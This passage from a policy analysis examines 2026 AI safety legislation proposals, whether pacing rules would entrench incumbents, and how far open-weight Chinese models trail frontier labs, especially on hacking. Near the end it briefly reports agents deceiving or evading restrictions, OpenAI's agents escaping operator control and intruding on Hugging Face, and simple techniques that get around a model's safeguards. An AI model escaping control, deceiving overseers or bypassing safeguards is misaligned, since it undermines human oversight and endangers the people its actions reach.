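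The order may be why Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill in Congress that autumn, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale of a catastrophe under SB 53 (over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge. A halt would last 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

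The draft was also weaker than the framework on evaluators. In June Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund and assigning them at random. The October draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. The draft would also have overridden laws such as SB 53.

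Charlie Bullock, who has criticized federal preemption, judged Anthropic's draft more kindly (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Bullock thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in its rule-making and emergency powers, which a hostile president could most easily turn against one company. The draft gave auditors better access to information than the Act did. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that the draft left out some things the company wanted and that he would revise the wording on preemption (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

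The private draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wants than its public essays. It kept high thresholds, so it would have had little effect on small rivals. It also lightened the duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors, which weakens the rules rather than pulling up the ladder.

### From evaluators to a speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps for "pacing" AI, or slowing it without stopping it. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies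 spent it making models behave as intended.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it cannot keep a competitor out or stop a signatory from cutting corners.

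Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation on 30 November. His five principles were:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
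4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency blocks models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

The fourth principle responds to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei feared that a model might one day build its successor without human involvement, and that the successor might do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR had just found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

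Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed it. His position on preemption differed sharply from the bill his company had been circulating weeks before.

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques improved, and wanted developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

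Reinforcement learning is a problem for perplexity thresholds as well as compute thresholds, because it can make a model much more capable while barely changing its perplexity score. OpenAI partly allowed for this by proposing other tests alongside the perplexity threshold.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Limit on speed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, possibly only through a court | None | Law, if enacted |
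| White House accord, September | Nobody | None | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | None | Law, if enacted |
| Amodei's November essay | The government, through a set process | A 60 to 90 day wait, and capability thresholds | Law, if enacted |
| OpenAI's November post | Not specified | Capability thresholds | Shared standards |

### The case that incumbents would gain

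Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with such rules, so incumbents would write them and shut out competitors (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Embedded evaluators are a fixed cost. If a company had to host ten of them at $400,000 each, the $4 million a year would be 0.8% of revenue at $500 million and 0.008% at $50 billion. But the cost of evaluators alone would not keep anyone out, because a company below Anthropic's thresholds would pay nothing, and a challenger with no revenue and a $1 billion research budget would spend 0.4% of that budget.

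Coordinated slowing is a more serious worry because it resembles a cartel. Suppose two companies each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to take customers from each other. If both agreed to wait nine months, each would spend about $6.7 billion a year instead of $10 billion and lose no customers to the other. The public would get better models later and possibly pay more for them. The agreement would also favor whichever company was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it.

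Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement under American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's claim that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law would avoid the antitrust problem, but it could still reduce competition, so the harm it prevented would have to justify it.

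The events of autumn 2026 do not look much like a cartel. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and an agreement to slow down would not last long if a member that large ignored it. Cartels also usually want to stop newcomers, whereas Amodei would let smaller companies go as fast as they liked. OpenAI's version fits the charge better, because companies would agree on the standards among themselves and, as Diario TI notes, the government has no specific role.

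### How independent are the evaluators?

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom he expects to earn far less than the Anthropic staff beside them and eventually to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR is not meaningfully independent and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

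METR has some publicly documented ties to people connected to Anthropic. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano was one of the first trustees of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, a post he left in 2024. The center also received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. METR also has a tie to OpenAI, where its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work.

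METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, though the companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. It said this before its work inside Anthropic, so its statements do not establish who pays for that work. The old connections show how small the field is, but none of them shows that METR softened a finding.

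Control over information is a bigger problem than money. According to Diario TI's summary, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic kept much of the evidence behind METR's November findings out of the published report for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because it would expose trade secrets. A law could set the terms of access and stop a company from ending it after a bad report. Amodei asked for mandatory access, so Karpf is wrong to suggest that he simply trusts the industry to regulate itself.

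### Open models

Evaluators, like a licensing agency, would probably demand more from an open release, because nobody can recall it. The waiting period could be even harder on open developers. Amodei writes that a new model "cannot be used" to improve future frontier models during the wait. If that rule covers outside users, a closed developer can enforce it through its terms of service and by monitoring its customers. An open developer has no way to monitor people who download the weights, so it might have to withhold the weights for the full 60 to 90 days.

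The delay would affect an open developer only if its model were significantly more capable than existing ones. Many open developers are also below Anthropic's thresholds. The most exposed are large companies that might release a leading model openly, and the delay would put them at a disadvantage against closed rivals.

### Whom the waiting period would slow

A company does not stop work during the wait, because it can go on using its previous model. Suppose the old model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as they would unaided, and the new one lets them work twice as fast. In a 90-day wait they do 135 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. The missing 45 days' worth would take 22.5 days to do with the new model, so the company falls behind by that much. The general formula is

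delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

| Wait | Delay if the new model doubles unaided speed | Delay if it triples it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 45 days |

The rule has the most effect when a new model is a big improvement, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to study it. A company that trained two such models a year would lose 30 to 90 days a year under a 60- to 90-day wait.

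Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a much more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. His median estimate was that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain.

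Followers would mostly gain. If a company is six months behind the leader, exempt from the wait and otherwise keeping pace, and the leader loses 45 days a year, the gap would shrink to about four and a half months after one year. The follower may gain less if it learns from the leader's models, since slower progress at the frontier would give it less to copy. It may gain more because the wait applies to research but not sales, so a follower whose own models are not at the frontier could buy access to the leader's new model and use it for research while the leader could not. Most developers' terms forbid using a model to build a competitor, which would limit this.

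Lawmakers could still disadvantage followers by choosing the wrong comparison. Suppose the best existing model scores 100 on some test, and a follower improves from 70 to 98. The follower need not wait if "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than any existing model's, but it must wait just as it catches up if the phrase means greater than those of the same developer's last model. Anthropic's voluntary rule uses the first meaning, because it covers only models that advance the frontier. A company that lobbied for the second meaning would be open to the charge of ladder-pulling.

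A newcomer that did reach the frontier might lose more time than an incumbent, because it would have no strong earlier model to fall back on. In the example above, it would lose 45 days of a 90-day wait, twice what the incumbent would lose, unless it could buy access to a rival's model.

Chinese developers would gain most, since an American law would not bind them. Amodei put the American lead at 6 to 12 months at best. He proposed protecting it with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, according to Diario TI. This is the part of his plan most plainly meant to hold followers back. He defends it on national security grounds, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

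### The delays that companies report

The main reply to the critics is that the companies have already accepted setbacks. In August, as Fortune reported, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. In November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

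Nearly all of this is self-reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Some delay probably did happen, because the company had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. How much the delay slowed Anthropic is less clear. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time.

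Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the six weeks postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both could be right, because six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a competitor but does little to slow the whole field if the competitor keeps going.

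Anthropic's voluntary wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants from Congress. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

### Critics who want a harder stop

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait almost absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop. Even if the most dangerous models were six generations away, six such waits would add up to only 84 days, and a company that kept working with its older models would lose less time than that.

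Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He supports all of Amodei's testing and evaluation measures but thinks solving the technical problems will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He and Amodei disagree about the size of the danger, which makes the ladder-pulling charge look secondary. If Lifland is right, the proposals fail because they do too little to restrain the incumbents.

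Karpf doubts that the industry has any right to set the terms. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) similarly criticizes the October draft, which would not have covered AI-powered fraud or any danger expected to kill only a few people. It also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

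Mowshowitz supports most of the November principles but thinks they would do little to make a reluctant company do good work. Companies already test their models, and he expects a developer such as Meta or xAI could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being honest about the risks. He cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a warning. His objection applies even to a law with perfect thresholds, because a follower and an incumbent could both comply on paper without becoming any safer.

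## Follower developers who caught up

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's. DeepSeek published the weights and described its training method. A week after the release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

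A rule can entrench incumbents only if it slows the companies trailing them. Those companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu (now Z.ai), all of which have published model weights. Their best-documented models used too little compute to be covered by the American state laws, so they show how fast followers move when those laws don't apply, but not whether followers would move as fast under them.

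### How far behind they are

Evaluators usually measure the gap in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time between a follower's release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on one widely used index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap does not show how long a follower would need to gain those nine points.

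Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In its May 2026 update, which covered the period since January, it found a lag of four months.

CAISI, the federal testing office, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model on a scale where 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

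Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave them 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. CAISI has also tested GLM-5.2, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Evaluator and date | Follower | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Broad index | 3 months |
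| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Broad index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All fields; hacking alone | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks, simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

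CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Epoch AI put it six or seven months behind. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed, but on Epoch AI's broad measure it grew by a month. Almost every estimate falls between three and eight months.

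### Test scores and everyday use

Follower developers look closest to the leaders on tests they choose themselves. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but CAISI, which chose its tests in advance, found a gap of eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and 44% against 78% on an unpublished test that asked models to rewrite software in another programming language. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data.

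*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar result by comparing public and private benchmarks. The public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that public benchmarks also overstated the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It matched or narrowly trailed the best American models on the usual tests but seemed brittle in a way that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'". Clark co-founded Anthropic, a rival of Moonshot, so he isn't a neutral judge.

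Long tasks also magnify small differences. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such jobs, while one that does so 97% of the time finishes 22%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a gap of this kind. On a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did about 20 times.

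Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. People who test open models privately often rent them from outside hosts, which may run them badly, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to optimise them. In the newest comparison, from November 2026, the security firm A Security had models look for planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test left out Anthropic's models and measured a narrow skill.

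Use has grown along with the scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

### How followers catch up

Followers start with the advantage of knowing that something works. OpenAI had to find out whether a model could learn to reason by trial and reward, while DeepSeek already knew it was possible. Once DeepSeek published a recipe, other laboratories could copy it and skip many of the failed experiments.

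Open weights also help followers catch up. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. A company that downloads a strong base model can try to improve it the same way without paying to train the base. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that if progress stopped depending on ever larger initial training runs, more companies would reach the frontier and compute thresholds would miss them.

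The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, though estimates of the rate differ. The 44-fold fall for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019 equals about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for language models halves every eight months, or falls 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed four times a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^26 FLOP capability needs only 10^25 |
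|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years |
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years |

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued that much of the measured gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale.

Even the fastest of these rates is too slow to explain the catch-up on its own. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. At Amodei's rate, matching GPT-5 should have taken about half its compute. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as much. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and K2.5 may have been tuned to the tests, but part of the difference could come from distillation.

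Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its models at scale. The alleged campaign used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense, since the public versions of American models block much hacking work, and a model trained on their answers would learn little about it.

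Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks. Followers still want more of these chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

### Why the leaders keep their customers

If a follower can match the best model of a few months earlier with a fraction of the compute, a yearly audit of the leaders is unlikely to keep it out of the market. Market shares support this. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a concentration index (HHI) of 2,770, and American merger authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

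Safety laws cannot have caused this, because Menlo made its estimate before SB 53 took effect. The ranking had also changed quickly. Menlo put OpenAI at 50% and Anthropic at 12% in 2023. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures call for some caution.)

Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek had explained in 2023 why such a market might concentrate without any help from regulators. Training a leading model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, and serving one more customer costs little. The company with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost, and the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They wanted competition authorities to stop the leaders from extending their power into products built on their models. They also wanted regulators to set standards, including safety standards, because customers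 with few alternatives cannot discipline a careless supplier.

Followers have found it much easier to match the leaders' scores than to win their customers. Menlo found that Chinese open models had about 1% of business use in 2025. A study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz put their share at about 13% on OpenRouter, which lets developers switch between hundreds of models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used models there by June 2026. Developers who can switch easily try cheaper models, while large companies seem to care more about existing contracts, support and trust in the supplier.

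Z.ai's revenue doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. If it doubled again in 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Cloutier and colleagues put above $65 billion, would still be about 300 times larger. Even so, Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to about $65 billion by mid-July. The hypothetical $10 million compliance bill from earlier examples would equal nearly 10% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue but only 0.015% of its July market value.

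New companies also kept entering the field. In November 2025 CAISI described a growing number of Chinese developers at the open-weight frontier. Xiaomi published its first language model in April 2025 and one with 309 billion parameters that December.

These entrants are Chinese, however, so their experience is less relevant to an American start-up that hopes to train a frontier model. Such a company needs far more money than DeepSeek spent on V3 to lead rather than follow, and capital, chips and customers are much bigger obstacles for it than the state laws.

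### Rules that could stop the catch-up

A disclosure rule does not block any of the ways followers can catch up. It may help them, because they can read the leaders' safety reports to learn which tests to run.

Pre-approval, by contrast, could widen a follower's lag. Suppose a developer of open models is four months behind a closed-model leader, and an agency takes two months to review closed models but six to review open ones. Customers would get the follower's model eight months after the leader's. A ban on publishing the weights of models with strong hacking skills would go further, since it would also take away the base models that other companies build on.

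An American law could stop American cloud companies from hosting Z.ai's weights and American businesses from using them, even though it could not stop Z.ai from publishing them in China. That would send some of those customers back to the closed incumbents. Foreign open models can be much cheaper to use. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An incumbent that asked for restrictions on foreign open models would be asking for protection from its cheapest competitors, even if its safety argument were sound.

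China offers a partial test of a permission rule. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who in practice test the model before launch. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the rule did not prevent entry. It may have helped domestic companies by keeping out ChatGPT and other foreign rivals.

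The Chinese review is a poor model for a frontier licence because it mostly concerns what a chatbot says, and a model that passes can still help a foreign criminal write an exploit. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, on subjects such as political content, discrimination and personal rights. The rules also exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover the release of weights that people abroad can download.

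### How soon dangerous abilities spread

Followers' short lag behind the leaders weakens the charge of ladder-pulling, but also the case that rules for a few leaders will keep people safe. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses, using the best closed systems, before anyone can download equally capable models without safeguards. It estimates this gap at four to seven months. The pacing proposals of late 2026 would shorten it if they slowed only the leaders.

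AISI would not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic then reported that the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The gap was wider in other tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

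The open models can already do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and badly protected businesses, of which there are a great many.

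Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about hospitals for now, though a defender that can run the best open model on its own computers is better off than one that must wait for a company's approval.

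### Safety work at the followers

The leading American companies all had safety frameworks by the time SB 53 passed, while the followers had promised more than they delivered. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made a vaguer pledge that December. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded companies' safety practices a year later, neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek had published a framework. Both received grades of about D, as did Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks.

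The followers also published fewer test results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting results on hacking, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards. CAISI tested some of these areas and found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models. It resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models.

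Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before. Amodei argues that companies copy one another's good practices, partly to attract staff, and Z.ai's staged release resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

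The resemblance ended after two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, whereas anyone can now download GLM-5.3. Z.ai had added filters for risky requests and trained the model to refuse malicious ones. But the filters are not included with the downloaded weights, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques got around the safeguards.

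The leading developers have had worse publicly known accidents than the followers. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that described deception or attempts to evade restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any of those agents had escaped its operator's control, as OpenAI's agents did. The difference may be because Chinese companies run fewer agents or disclose less.

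Outsiders can at least check an open model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers, which nobody can do with a closed model unless its owner agrees. Governments can therefore test models from developers that no American or European disclosure law covers, but only once the weights are public. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the release.
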